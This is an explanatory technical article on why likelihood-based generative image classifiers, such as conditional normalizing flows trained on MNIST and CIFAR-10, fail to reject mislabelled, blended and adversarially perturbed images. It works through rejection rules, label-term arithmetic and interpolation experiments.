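# Why generative classifiers fail to reject ambiguous and adversarial images

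## What is a generative classifier, and why was it expected to reject inputs it cannot classify?

A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. Most image classifiers are discriminative: a network takes the image x and outputs a probability p(y|x) for each class y, without having to learn what images look like. A generative classifier instead estimates p(x|y), the likelihood of the image x given class y, for every class and picks the class with the highest likelihood. Because such a model describes the images as well as their labels, many researchers expected it to give a noticeably low likelihood to any image it could not classify reliably, so that a simple threshold would be enough to reject those images.

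*On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) described a prevailing consensus in favour of discriminative methods and quoted the statistician Vladimir Vapnik's argument that one should solve the classification problem directly rather than solve a more general problem along the way. The paper found that logistic regression, the discriminative method, reached a lower error given enough training data, but that naive Bayes, a generative method that treats the input features as independent within each class, could approach its own (higher) error with far fewer examples. For images, the more general problem is hard because it requires estimating a probability density over hundreds or thousands of pixel values. One of the main reasons to attempt it anyway was that generative classifiers promised a principled way to reject inputs they could not classify.

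### From likelihoods to class probabilities

Bayes' rule turns the class-conditional likelihoods p(x|y) into class probabilities:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x), where p(x) = Σ p(x|y′) p(y′), summed over all classes y′.

Here p(y) is the prior (the share of inputs that belong to class y), p(x) is the marginal likelihood of the image whatever its class, and p(y|x) is the posterior. Dividing by p(x) makes the posterior sum to one over the classes, but it also removes information about how likely the image is overall. Suppose an unusual background lowers log p(x|y) by 500 for every class. The marginal likelihood then falls by a factor of e⁵⁰⁰, but the posterior does not change, because the differences between the class log-likelihoods are the same as before.

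### Conditional normalizing flows

Much of the evidence on rejection comes from normalizing flows, because a flow gives the likelihood exactly. A flow is an invertible network f that maps an image x to a point f(x) with the same number of dimensions in a "latent" space, where the density q has a simple form such as a Gaussian. To get from the latent density to a density over images, one has to correct for the way f stretches or squeezes space. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) illustrates the correction in one dimension: if one stretches a uniform density of 1 on the interval from 0 to 1 over the interval from 0 to 2, the density drops to ½, since the same probability now covers twice the length. In many dimensions the local change in volume is the absolute determinant of the Jacobian J, the matrix of partial derivatives of f, and the change-of-variables formula reads

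log p(x) = log q(f(x)) + log |det J(x)|.

Computing this determinant for an arbitrary network would take far too long, so designers build flows from special layers. *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard layer, which splits its input into two halves. The layer copies one half unchanged, and multiplies and shifts the other by amounts it computes from the first. It is invertible as long as no multiplier is zero, and its log-determinant is the sum of the logarithms of the multipliers' absolute values. The log-determinant of a stack of layers is the sum of the layers' log-determinants.

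A flow becomes a classifier once the latent space holds one Gaussian for each class. In the version of Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification*, every Gaussian has unit variance and its own mean μ_y, so that

log p(x|y) = −½ ‖f(x) − μ_y‖² + log |det J(x)| + constant.

The Jacobian term does not contain y, so it cancels when one compares classes. With equal priors, the classifier picks the class whose mean is nearest to f(x). The Jacobian term remains in p(x), so it can raise or lower the likelihood, and thus affect any decision to reject based on it, without affecting the classification.

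This literature also uses variational autoencoders and autoregressive models. A variational autoencoder generates an image from a short random code and yields only a lower bound on the log-likelihood. *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) trained a separate one for each class. An autoregressive model such as PixelCNN multiplies the probabilities of each pixel value given all the values before it, which again gives an exact likelihood. Most experiments use either MNIST, which contains 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits at 28 × 28 pixels, or CIFAR-10, which contains 60,000 colour photographs at 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes such as cats, frogs and airplanes.

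Researchers usually report how well a model fits such images in bits per dimension, which is the negative log-likelihood in base 2 divided by the number of input values. A lower value means a better fit. Dividing by the number of input values makes large differences look small. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 input values, so a difference of 0.01 bits per dimension is about 31 bits over the whole image, or a likelihood ratio of nearly two billion.

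### Which inputs should a classifier refuse?

The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces classifiers that may decline to answer back at least to work by Chow and by Hellman in 1970. It separates ambiguity rejection, which covers regions where classes overlap or where the model cannot recover the right label, from novelty rejection, which covers inputs too different from the training data. In either case, a stricter threshold rejects more inputs, so *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) treats the choice of threshold as a trade-off between the reject rate and the error rate.

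Fetaya and colleagues examined three kinds of input that a good generative classifier ought to catch. A wrongly labelled input is an ordinary image paired with the wrong class, such as a photograph of a cat that an annotator or the classifier has labelled "dog". The image itself is normal, so p(x) should be high and only p(x|dog) should be low. An ambiguous input fits two or more classes about equally. The standard example is a blend of two images, in which each pixel is a weighted average of the corresponding pixels in the originals. An adversarially perturbed input is a genuine image that someone has altered slightly to make the classifier err. In the *PixelDefend* experiments (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017), the attacker could typically change each colour value by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, which people barely notice.

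Most work on outlier detection deals with images unrelated to the model's classes, such as a photograph of a house number given to a model of animals and vehicles. Such an image need not resemble any training image. By contrast, a wrongly labelled image comes from the training distribution, a blend consists entirely of material from known classes, and an adversarial image stays within a tiny distance of a real one. By 2019, likelihood already had a poor record on unrelated images. Fetaya and colleagues cite work by Nalisnick and others in which generative models often gave higher likelihoods to an unrelated dataset than to their own training data. Fetaya and colleagues were more hopeful about the other three cases, because there the model's knowledge of the classes is directly relevant to the decision.

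### Three rejection rules

A generative classifier computes several numbers that could be compared with a threshold to decide whether to reject an input. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, proposed three such rules and tested them on their "deep Bayes" classifiers, which are based on variational autoencoders.

The marginal rule rejects an image when −log p(x) exceeds a threshold, which Li and colleagues set at the average of −log p(x) over the training data plus α standard deviations. The logit rule does the same with −log p(x,y), where y is the predicted class and p(x,y) = p(x|y) p(y), and it has a separate threshold for each class. The divergence rule uses only the posterior. It averages the posterior vectors of the training images in each class, and rejects a new image if its own vector is unusually far from the average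 for its predicted class. Li and colleagues measured that distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence or by total variation, two standard measures of how much probability distributions differ. A discriminative classifier could use the divergence rule just as well, since the rule doesn't require the likelihood of x.

They illustrated which points each rule rejects using data scattered around two crossing rings, one ring per class, with thresholds set to reject 10% of the training data. The marginal and logit rules rejected points far from both rings. The logit rule also rejected wrongly labelled points, which lay off the ring of their assigned class. The marginal rule cannot detect these because p(x) does not depend on the label. The total variation rule rejected the ambiguous points where the rings cross.

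### An example with two classes on a line

The difference between an uncertain posterior and a low likelihood is easiest to see in one dimension. Suppose two equally common classes, A and B, are Gaussians with standard deviation 1 and means −m and +m. The log-odds of B over A at a point x are 2mx, which is linear in x. Logistic regression also models the log-odds as linear in x, and Ng and Jordan pair it with the Gaussian model as its discriminative counterpart. The table gives the values for well-separated classes (m = 4) and overlapping classes (m = 1).

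| Class means | Point x | Posterior of B | p(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 and +4 | 4, the centre of B | above 0.999 | 0.199 |
| −4 and +4 | 0, the midpoint | 0.5 | 0.00013 |
| −4 and +4 | 20, far outside | above 0.999 | 5 × 10⁻⁵⁷ |
| −1 and +1 | 1, the centre of B | 0.88 | 0.226 |
| −1 and +1 | 0, the midpoint | 0.5 | 0.242 |

At the midpoint, the posterior is split evenly in both cases. When the classes are far apart, the midpoint is about 1,500 times less likely than the centre of a class, and its −log p(x) is more than nine standard deviations above average, so the marginal rule rejects it at any reasonable setting. When the classes overlap, the midpoint is the most likely point on the line, so the marginal rule accepts it. The logit rule also accepts it, because −log p(x,y) at the midpoint equals the average for members of the class. Even the divergence rule accepts it at α = 1 or more,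 since split posteriors are common in the training data when classes overlap this much. *Classification with Reject Option* uses a fixed cut-off on the largest class probability, which would reject the midpoint in both cases.

The point at 20, by contrast, lies 16 standard deviations from B, the nearer class, yet its posterior for B is practically 1 because A is even further away. Any rule based only on the posterior would accept it.

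### The case for hope

One argument for generative classifiers is that they have to assign a probability to the entire image, while a discriminative network can ignore whatever it doesn't need to separate the classes. If a few textures are enough to tell cats from trucks in the training data, a discriminative network can discard the rest of the image, and an attacker needs to forge only those textures. A flow is invertible, so it cannot discard any part of its input, and Fetaya and colleagues took this as a reason why such models might be harder to fool. Schott and colleagues argued similarly that an image the model labels as a bus should contain actual bus features, and that a model of what buses look like provides a way to check this.

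A second advantage is that the likelihoods p(x|y), unlike the posterior, do not have to sum to one across classes, so they can all be high or all be low. Mackowiak and colleagues point out that this distinguishes an input that fits both classes from one that fits neither, whereas the posterior can be even in both cases. Discriminative networks are known to fail badly on inputs that fit no class, and Schott and colleagues had in mind images that look like pure noise but still receive confident labels. They also noticed that Bayes' rule alone does not fix this, as the point 20 above shows, so they added a small constant to every class's likelihood before normalising. This makes the posterior uniform wherever all the likelihoods are tiny.

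Using the same model to classify and reject inputs also matters. Earlier defences often added a separate generative model to a discriminative classifier. Hendrickx and colleagues observe that a rejector which shares no information with the predictor often performs worse, because it cannot always account for the predictor's particular mistakes. Li and colleagues pointed out that the two networks may represent the data quite differently, so an input could fool the classifier and still pass the detector. To make a generative classifier choose "dog" over "cat", an attacker must raise p(x|dog) relative to p(x|cat), and the logit rule uses the same p(x|dog) to decide whether to reject the input.

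The argument most relevant to blends is based on accuracy. Fetaya and colleagues reasoned that a classifier works well only if class-conditional likelihood decreases towards the decision boundary, so a highly accurate model might use likelihood to reject inputs from the wrong class, even if likelihood fails on unrelated images. The one-dimensional example supports this. The well-separated classes allow an error rate of about 3 in 100,000 and the overlapping classes about 16 in 100, and only the well-separated pair has a sparse region in the middle. But this is partly because the classes are Gaussian. Two classes spread uniformly over adjoining intervals, say from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2, can be classified perfectly with no dip in p(x) at the boundary. Accuracy requires one class's likelihood to fall *relative to the other's* across the boundary. The likelihood between the classes may still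 be high in absolute terms, depending on how the model distributes probability there.

### The off-manifold conjecture

The hope that generative classifiers would reject adversarial inputs rested on the off-manifold conjecture. Only a tiny fraction of all possible arrays of pixel values look like photographs, and a common assumption is that these lie on or near a "manifold", a thin surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. The conjecture is that adversarial inputs lie away from this surface. If so, a discriminative network errs on them because its training data never covered that region, and a good density model should assign them low probability. Li and colleagues argued that if a generative classifier is sufficiently accurate, the marginal and logit rules will accept an input only if it lies close to the manifold of its predicted class. The prediction must then be correct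 unless the input is ambiguous, and the divergence rule is meant to catch ambiguous inputs.

Song and colleagues had found encouraging evidence that a generative model could detect adversarial images. They trained a PixelCNN on clean CIFAR-10 images and used it to score adversarial images that several attacks had produced against a separate network, which was 92% accurate on ordinary test images. Changes of about 3% of the colour range systematically lowered the log-likelihood, although the PixelCNN had no information about the attacks or the network under attack. They could then flag an image by ranking its likelihood among those of the training images. The evidence was limited because the attacks targeted only the classifier and did not try to keep the likelihood high. Random noise of the same size also lowered the likelihood without reducing accuracy as much, so a low likelihood in this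 experiment indicated altered pixels more than misclassification.

Later work qualified the conjecture but did not fully refute it. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) reports that ordinary adversarial examples do leave the manifold, but that an attacker who searches along an approximation of the manifold finds adversarial examples there too. According to *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022), on-manifold attacks succeed more often than off-manifold ones. The question is hard to settle with natural images because nobody knows exactly where the manifold lies. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) therefore uses synthetic images, and notes that defences built on the conjecture have a poor record.

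The clearest evidence that adversarial inputs can lie on the data manifold also comes from synthetic data. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a network to distinguish points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. The spheres are the exact data manifold, so they could restrict the attack to it by holding each point's distance from the centre fixed. The network made no errors on 20 million random test points, but the attack found errors on the inner sphere at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The network was discriminative, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model of p(x|y) would also give those points a high likelihood under the wrong class.

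## How much of an image's likelihood depends on its class?

Very little of an image's likelihood depends on its class. A typical flow trained on CIFAR-10 gives an image a negative log-likelihood of about 10,750 bits, and knowing the class can reduce that by at most 3.3 bits. Nearly all of the difference in likelihood between photographs comes from details that vary within a class, such as background, pose and texture. These details don't affect which class the model picks, but they largely determine whether the image passes a likelihood threshold.

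### The image term and the label term

Researchers usually train a conditional flow by maximum likelihood, which means adjusting its parameters to make the training images and their labels as probable as possible under the model. Since p(x,y) = p(x) p(y|x), the loss for each labelled image is a sum of two terms:

−log p(x,y) = −log p(x) − log p(y|x).

Fetaya and colleagues base much of their diagnosis on this identity. The image term, −log p(x), measures how well the model predicts the pixels. The label term, −log p(y|x), is the same classification loss that a discriminative network minimises. A perfect classifier has a label term of zero. A model that ignores the image and gives each of C classes probability 1/C has a label term of exactly log C. Ignoring the label therefore costs at most log C, however good the alternative is. For ten classes this is 3.3 bits, or 2.3 nats. (A nat is the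 unit that results from using natural logarithms, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.)

At 3.5 bits per dimension, the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image take 10,752 bits to encode, so the label accounts for at most 0.03% of the loss. Fetaya and colleagues padded their MNIST images to 32 × 32 pixels, which gives 1,024 values at roughly 1 bit each. The label's share there is still only about 0.3%.

A similar limit holds for each individual image. When the classes are equally common, p(x) is the average of the class-conditional likelihoods, so none of them can be more than C times p(x). With ten classes, conditioning on the correct class can raise an image's log-likelihood by at most 3.3 bits. There is no limit on how much conditioning on a wrong class can lower it. In principle, p(x|dog) could be thousands of bits lower than p(x|cat) for a photograph of a cat, and a rejection rule based on likelihood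 needs such a drop.

Maximum likelihood barely rewards a wide likelihood gap between classes. Once the correct class has a posterior of 99%, the label term is about 0.01 nats, so lowering the likelihood of the other classes further can reduce the loss by at most that amount. A wide gap also increases the loss whenever the model is wrong. Suppose a model misclassifies 16% of images and always puts its chosen class g nats ahead of the others. Its average label term is then about 0.16g. Once g passes 14, this exceeds 2.3 nats, and the loss would be lower if the model ignored the labels. This is only a rough guide, because real models are less confident on some images than on others, but a uniform gap of 500 nats would need an error rate below 0.5% to do better than ignoring the labels.

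Fetaya and colleagues suspected that the penalty for confident mistakes might push the classes together. They replaced the latent Gaussians with Laplace and Cauchy densities, which penalise outliers less, and saw no significant difference. They also tried a form of label smoothing, in which the model allows for a small chance that the label is wrong, and report that it had little or no effect on the trade-off between accuracy and likelihood.

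### Labels barely change measured likelihoods

Van den Oord, Espeholt and colleagues (2016) had already made the same calculation for image generation in *Conditional Image Generation with PixelCNN Decoders*. A label from the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, carries only about 0.003 bits per dimension for a 32 × 32 image. They had thought that conditioning on the label might still improve the log-likelihood significantly, but they found no big difference. The generated images, however, looked much better. A person judging a picture of a dog cares a great deal about whether it looks like a dog, but this has almost no effect on the likelihood.

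The improved PixelCNN in *PixelCNN++* (2017) even did slightly worse with labels. It reached 2.92 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 without them and 2.94 with them, because conditioning on the class made overfitting harder to avoid. That 0.02 difference is about 61 bits per image, or 18 times the most the label could have saved. Flows behave similarly. The best CIFAR-10 model in *Masked Autoregressive Flow for Density Estimation* (2017) scored 4.31 bits per dimension when trained without labels and 4.30 when trained with them and summed over the ten classes, a difference no larger than the error bars.

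*A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) gives a more extreme example of large errors that barely affect a model's likelihood. Mixing an excellent density model with white noise, so that 99% of the samples are noise, lowers the log-likelihood of any image by at most log 100, or 4.61 nats. Different CIFAR-10 models can differ by thousands of nats, so a researcher comparing average likelihoods would hardly notice the noise, and would have as much trouble noticing that a model had ignored the labels.

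### Why a confident classifier can accept a wrong label

When a detail in an image shifts every class's log-likelihood by the same amount, the shift cancels in the posterior, as the Jacobian term does in a flow. A likelihood-based rejection rule compares the image's likelihood with a threshold set using other images, so the shift remains and can affect whether the image is rejected.

An ordinary discriminative network computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. Adding the same constant to all the scores for an image leaves those probabilities unchanged. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) introduces a method, JEM, that treats each score as log p(x,y) up to an unknown constant that is the same for all images. Adding a constant to all of one image's scores then changes log p(x), so JEM trains this shift, which an ordinary classifier leaves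 unused, to model the images.

Experiments with flows and other models show how strongly likelihood responds to properties that have little to do with the class:

- *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) reports that greying images, by moving their pixel values closer to the middle of the range, raises their likelihood. A greyed cat is still a cat.
- *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) describes a controlled test with a flow called Glow, trained on CIFAR-10. Averaging noise images over larger and larger blocks made them simpler, down to a single flat colour, and the likelihood depended heavily on how far this had gone. Across image datasets, complexity accounted for most of the variance in likelihood.
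- According to *Autoregressive Generative Modeling with Noise Conditional Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2022), changes that people can barely see are enough to shift the average log-likelihood of standard models drastically.

Changing only an image's label isolates the effect of class on its likelihood. Fetaya and colleagues compared the likelihoods of real images under correct and wrong labels. On CIFAR-10, the two distributions overlapped so heavily that a threshold could not separate them, even though the model usually gave the correct label the highest likelihood. A threshold worked much better on MNIST.

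A model can be highly confident in a class even if the image's log-likelihood is only slightly higher under that class than under the others. Suppose a model gives the correct class a posterior of 0.99999 and divides the remaining 0.00001 equally among nine other classes. The correct class is then 900,000 times as likely as each of the others, a log-likelihood difference of 13.7 nats. Fetaya and colleagues put the difference at about 6, which matches base-10 logarithms rather than the natural logarithms normally used for likelihoods. Their argument still holds, because both numbers are tiny compared with the differences in log-likelihood between images.

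In a conditional flow with unit-variance Gaussians, two classes have an average log-likelihood gap of 13.7 nats when their means are about 5.2 apart. With this separation, the nearest mean identifies the class quite reliably. But a typical CIFAR-10 image, mapped to a latent space of 3,072 dimensions, lies about 55 from the mean of its own class and is almost as close to the wrong mean as to the right one. Even if the Jacobian term were the same for every image, random variation in the distance to the correct mean would move the log-likelihood by about 39 nats in either direction.

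### How well could a threshold do?

The usual summary of a detection score is the AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen image with a wrong label gets a lower likelihood than a randomly chosen image with the right one. A perfect score has an AUC of 1, and one no better than chance has an AUC of 0.5. The AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a poor choice of threshold can't explain a low value.

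If log-likelihood were normally distributed across images with a standard deviation of 500 nats, and a wrong label lowered it by 14 nats, the difference between two random images would have a standard deviation of about 707 nats and the AUC would be 0.508. An AUC of 0.9 would require a wrong label to lower the log-likelihood by about 900 nats. A gap that large would not help the classifier, because its posterior is already practically 1 at a small fraction of that gap.

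The assumed spread of 500 nats is probably too small, which makes the threshold look better than it is. *Masked Autoregressive Flow for Density Estimation* reports error bars of about ±26 nats for average log-likelihoods over 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. If these bars are two standard errors of the mean, the standard deviation across images is about 1,300 nats for logit-transformed pixel values. Results from the flow of Fetaya and colleagues suggest a similar spread. It averaged 3.53 bits per dimension, and a threshold of 4 bits per dimension accepted 78.6% of real test images. If the values are roughly normally distributed, their standard deviation is about 0.59 bits per dimension, or 1,260 nats over a whole image. With that standard deviation, a 14-nat gap gives an AUC of 0.503.

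The logit rule of Li and colleagues sets a separate threshold on −log p(x,y) for each class. This can correct for cats being harder to model than airplanes on average, but not for differences between individual cat photographs. Comparing an image's likelihood under one class with its likelihood under another would cancel most of the detail common to both, but it would no longer test whether the image is likely in absolute terms. It would also help only when an annotator supplied the wrong label, because if the classifier itself chose the wrong class, the likelihood ratio already favours that class.

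Training with labels also does little to improve the marginal likelihood as a rejection score. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* compares Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 with and without class labels, using p(x) to detect images from other datasets. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the AUC was 0.05 without labels and 0.07 with them, so both models nearly always gave the house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images. On CIFAR-100, which has photographs from 100 different classes, the AUC was 0.55 without labels and 0.51 with them.

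### What plain maximum likelihood yields

The small label term also affects accuracy. When Fetaya and colleagues trained a conditional version of Glow on CIFAR-10 by plain maximum likelihood, the model reached a competitive 3.47 bits per dimension but classified only 56.8% of test images correctly. They then tried two ways of giving the label more influence.

The first was reweighting. They divided the negative log-likelihood by the number of dimensions D and left the classification loss at full size:

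loss = −log p(x|y) / D − log p(y|x), with D = 3,072 for CIFAR-10.

At 3.5 bits per dimension, the first part is about 2.4 nats. The second part is 2.3 nats for a model that guesses uniformly, so the two are now similar in size. Accuracy rose to 83.2%, and the density fit worsened slightly to 3.54 bits per dimension.

The second was a split prior, which splits the latent variables into a small group for the class and a large group for everything else. Each class has its own Gaussian in the small group, centred on a vector with a 1 in that class's position and 0 elsewhere. The model predicts the large group from the class and the small group. Since the small group works like the class scores of a discriminative network, Fetaya and colleagues could weight the classification loss more heavily there without requiring thousands of other dimensions to separate the classes. This gave 84.0% accuracy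 at 3.53 bits per dimension.

They also trained a modified PixelCNN++ to check whether the problem was specific to flows. The original predicts each pixel with a mixture of ten components, and they assigned one component to each class. When trained with maximum likelihood alone, this model had the best density fit of all their models but an accuracy of 25.5%, where guessing would give 10%. Using only one component per class may have contributed to the low accuracy, but the same architecture reached 85.8% when they multiplied the classification loss by 1,000, so it can classify well.

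Other groups found the same pattern in hybrid models, which attach a classifier to the features of a flow instead of giving each class its own Gaussian. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Models with Deep and Invertible Features*, combined a flow with a linear classifier, and later work credits them with the weighted objective

λ log p(x) + log p(y|x).

Setting λ to 1 gives plain maximum likelihood, setting it to 1/D reduces the image term to its average per dimension, and setting it to 0 trains only the classifier. *Residual Flows for Invertible Generative Modeling* (2019) and *Invertible DenseNets with Concatenated LipSwish* (2021) tested these settings with newer types of invertible layer. The table lists their results on CIFAR-10 beside those of Fetaya and colleagues.

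| Model | Training | Accuracy | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional Glow | Plain maximum likelihood | 56.8% | 3.47 |
| Conditional Glow | Reweighted | 83.2% | 3.54 |
| Conditional Glow | Split prior | 84.0% | 3.53 |
| Modified PixelCNN++ | Plain maximum likelihood | 25.5% | 3.05 |
| Modified PixelCNN++ | Reweighted | 85.8% | 3.34 |
| Residual Flow hybrid | λ = 1 | 70.3% | 3.39 |
| Residual Flow hybrid | λ = 1/D | 90.5% | 3.62 |
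| Invertible DenseNet hybrid | λ = 1 | 75.7% | 3.31 |
| Invertible DenseNet hybrid | λ = 1/D | 90.8% | 3.49 |

Accuracy and bits per dimension are most informative for comparing models of the same type. Fetaya and colleagues, for instance, added channels of random noise to their flow's input, so its likelihoods are not exactly comparable with other published figures.

Within each type, the version trained by plain maximum likelihood has the best likelihood and the lowest accuracy. The plain flow and the split prior differ by only 0.06 bits per dimension, but this amounts to 184 bits per image, while perfect classification can improve the likelihood by at most 3.3 bits per image. A researcher who selected models only by likelihood would therefore choose the one that gets 43% of the labels wrong. For PixelCNN++, the corresponding difference is about 890 bits per image.

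*Residual Flows for Invertible Generative Modeling* also reports results on two datasets of digits, which help show that the amount of image detail matters more than the number or kind of classes. With λ = 1, the hybrids correctly classified 94.2% to 98.7% of MNIST digits, depending on the type of layer, but only 46.2% to 58.5% of the house numbers in SVHN. With λ = 1/D, accuracy on SVHN rose to at least 95.2% for every type of layer. Evidently the networks could learn to recognise digits in colour photographs once the pixels no longer dominated the loss.

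An accurate classifier can, in principle, also be a good density model. If a model could represent the true distribution of images and labels exactly, maximum likelihood would recover both p(x) and p(y|x). The trade-off arises because real networks have limited capacity and training time, and even a small improvement in predicting pixels reduces the loss by more than learning the classes does. Better architectures can reduce this trade-off. The invertible DenseNet was both more accurate than the Residual Flow and a better density model at λ = 1, although its training had not fully converged. Mackowiak and colleagues instead used an objective based on the information bottleneck, which explicitly sets the balance between the two terms.

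JEM is a more striking exception, with 92.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when trained on the sum of log p(x) and log p(y|x). However, it does not give exact likelihoods. Its normalising constant is unknown, so we cannot calculate its bits per dimension or compare it with the flows on that measure. A version trained on log p(x|y) reached only 30.1%, which resembles the PixelCNN++ result but has a different cause. In this version, each class has its own unknown normalising constant, and we cannot use Bayes' rule to compare the classes without those constants.

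## Does the model reject images that lie between two classes?

A conditional flow trained on MNIST gives low likelihoods to blends of two digits, as researchers had hoped. A flow trained on CIFAR-10 gives blends of two photographs slightly higher likelihoods than the photographs themselves, so a likelihood threshold does not reject them.

### The interpolation experiment

Fetaya and colleagues took two real images from different classes, x₀ and x₁, and moved from one to the other in a straight line:

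x_t = (1 − t) x₀ + t x₁, with t running from 0 to 1.

At t = 0.5 the result looks like a double exposure. The researchers used only originals that the model classified correctly and accepted under a fixed limit on −log p(x). The limit was 1.4 bits per dimension for MNIST, which accepts every test image, and 4 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10, which accepts 78.6% of test images. The researchers thought a decent generative model should at least assign low likelihood to images in the middle of the path.

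The MNIST model met this expectation. Over 1,487 pairs, the average log-likelihood fell as the blend moved away from either original, and the posteriors of both classes dropped quickly. When tested at 100 values of t along each path, the model accepted all 100 blends on only 0.5% of the paths. A path is excluded from that 0.5% if the model rejected even one of its blends, so the figure does not give the share of midpoints rejected. The same threshold rejected none of the real test images.

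On CIFAR-10, with 1,179 pairs, the average likelihood was slightly higher in the middle than at the ends. The model accepted every blend, although the same threshold rejects 21.4% of real test images. This comparison slightly favors the blends, because they were made only from originals that had already passed. But this selection cannot explain why no blend was rejected. If bits per dimension are roughly normally distributed across real images, about 3% of the accepted ones lie within 0.05 bits per dimension of the threshold. For about 70 of the 2,358 originals, then, even a slight fall in likelihood along the path would have caused a rejection.

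Fetaya and colleagues concluded that the model "mashes" the classes together, because one can move from one class's Gaussian to another's without passing through a region of low likelihood. A stricter threshold would not help much, since it would mostly reject more real images if blends are on average likelier than real images.

### Why a blend of two photographs can be so likely

Averaging two unrelated photographs lowers the contrast, because bright areas in one often coincide with darker areas in the other. If the pixel values of both photographs vary independently around the same mean with variance σ², their average has variance σ²/2, so its standard deviation is 29% lower. Differences between neighbouring pixels shrink by the same factor, so edges become fainter and each pixel becomes easier to predict from the pixels around it.

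By a rough calculation, a model that predicts each pixel with a Gaussian as wide as the local variation would save half a bit per dimension when the variance halves, or 1,536 bits over a CIFAR-10 image. The rise in likelihood that Fetaya and colleagues observed was small, so blending probably also lowers the likelihood in other ways. A double exposure contains outlines that cross and shapes that do not fit together, and a good model should assign these low probability. On CIFAR-10, the gain from lower contrast seems to slightly outweigh this effect.

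Experiments that change contrast or sharpness without blending support this explanation. Greying an image raises its likelihood, and *Kullback-Leibler Divergence-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Flow-Based Generative Models* (2020) shows that adjusting the contrast of an unrelated dataset shifts its likelihoods under a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. Earlier studies disagreed about whether likelihood could distinguish CIFAR-10 from CelebA, a set of face photographs that researchers shrink before the comparison. In *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests* (2022), bilinear resizing, which averages neighbouring pixels, gave results like those of the studies in which likelihood did poorly. Nearest-neighbour resizing, which copies single pixels and keeps the image sharper, gave results closer to those of a study in which likelihood worked.

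The same averaging makes MNIST digits less likely. Most pixels in a digit image are almost black or almost white, but a half-and-half blend of two digits is grey wherever only one of them has ink. A model that needs only about one bit per pixel must be predicting most pixels very precisely, so large areas of unexpected grey make an image much less likely.

### An illustration with a Gaussian

Even a simple density can be higher between two samples than at either of them. Take a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image. This is only an illustration, since photographs do not follow such a distribution. The log-density at a point x is −½‖x‖² plus a constant. A random sample has a squared length of about 3,072, with a standard deviation of 78. Two independent samples are nearly perpendicular, so their midpoint has a squared length of about 1,536, and its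 log-density is higher than theirs by

½ (3,072 − 1,536) = 768 nats.

A random sample would still almost never resemble the midpoint, whose squared length is almost 20 standard deviations below the average. At a fraction t of the way along the line, the gain is 3,072 × t(1 − t) nats, so it rises smoothly to a peak at the midpoint and then falls.

Giving each class its own Gaussian barely changes this. Suppose the means of two classes are again 5.2 apart, which is enough for a confident classifier. For the midpoint between a sample from each class, the distance between the means adds 2.6² to the squared distance from either mean. This lowers the midpoint's log-likelihood by 3.4 nats, while averaging the samples raises it by 768. The midpoint would be less likely than the samples only if the means were more than 78 apart. The average log-likelihood gap between the right and the wrong class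 would then be over 3,000 nats, far more than any classifier needs.

A real flow is nonlinear, so a blend of pixels does not land at the midpoint in latent space, and the Jacobian term changes along the way. The numbers above therefore cannot predict the curve for real images, but one result in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* is consistent with the Gaussian example. In the Gaussian, the gradient of the log-density has length ‖x‖, which is about 55 at a sample and 39 at a midpoint. The paper tested the length of this gradient as a detection score for several models, assuming that unusual images would have larger gradients. For a class-conditional Glow and interpolated CIFAR-10 images, the AUC was 0.01, which means the interpolated images almost always had smaller gradients than real ones. For a Glow trained without labels, it was 0.27. The class-conditional model's gradients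 therefore differed greatly between blends and real images, even though its likelihoods for the two groups overlapped heavily. Typicality tests are designed to detect differences of this kind.

### Training does little to keep blends out

Maximum likelihood only slightly penalises a model for wasting probability on unrealistic images, as the example of mixing in white noise showed. A model that reserved 1% of its probability for double exposures would lose about 0.01 nats on each real image, but it could give double exposures a high likelihood.

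High accuracy does not prevent this either. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) points out that one can mix a generative classifier with any other density without changing its accuracy:

p̃(x|y) = λ p(x|y) + (1 − λ) p_other(x).

The second term is the same for every class, so with equal priors it doesn't change which class has the highest likelihood, even when λ is close to 0 and nearly everything the model generates comes from p_other. If p_other is a density over double exposures, the classifier is just as accurate but gives double exposures a high likelihood. Its posterior would still become more even wherever the shared term dominates, so a rule based on the posterior could reject blends that the marginal rule accepts.

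### Is the problem specific to flows?

Du and Mordatch (2019), in *Implicit Generation and Modeling with Energy-Based Models*, gave a different explanation for high likelihoods between images. A flow must continuously transform one connected distribution into the distribution of images. If the images form separate clusters, the flow cannot fully disconnect them, so it leaves spurious density between them. Energy-based models learn an unnormalised density directly, so they do not have this constraint.

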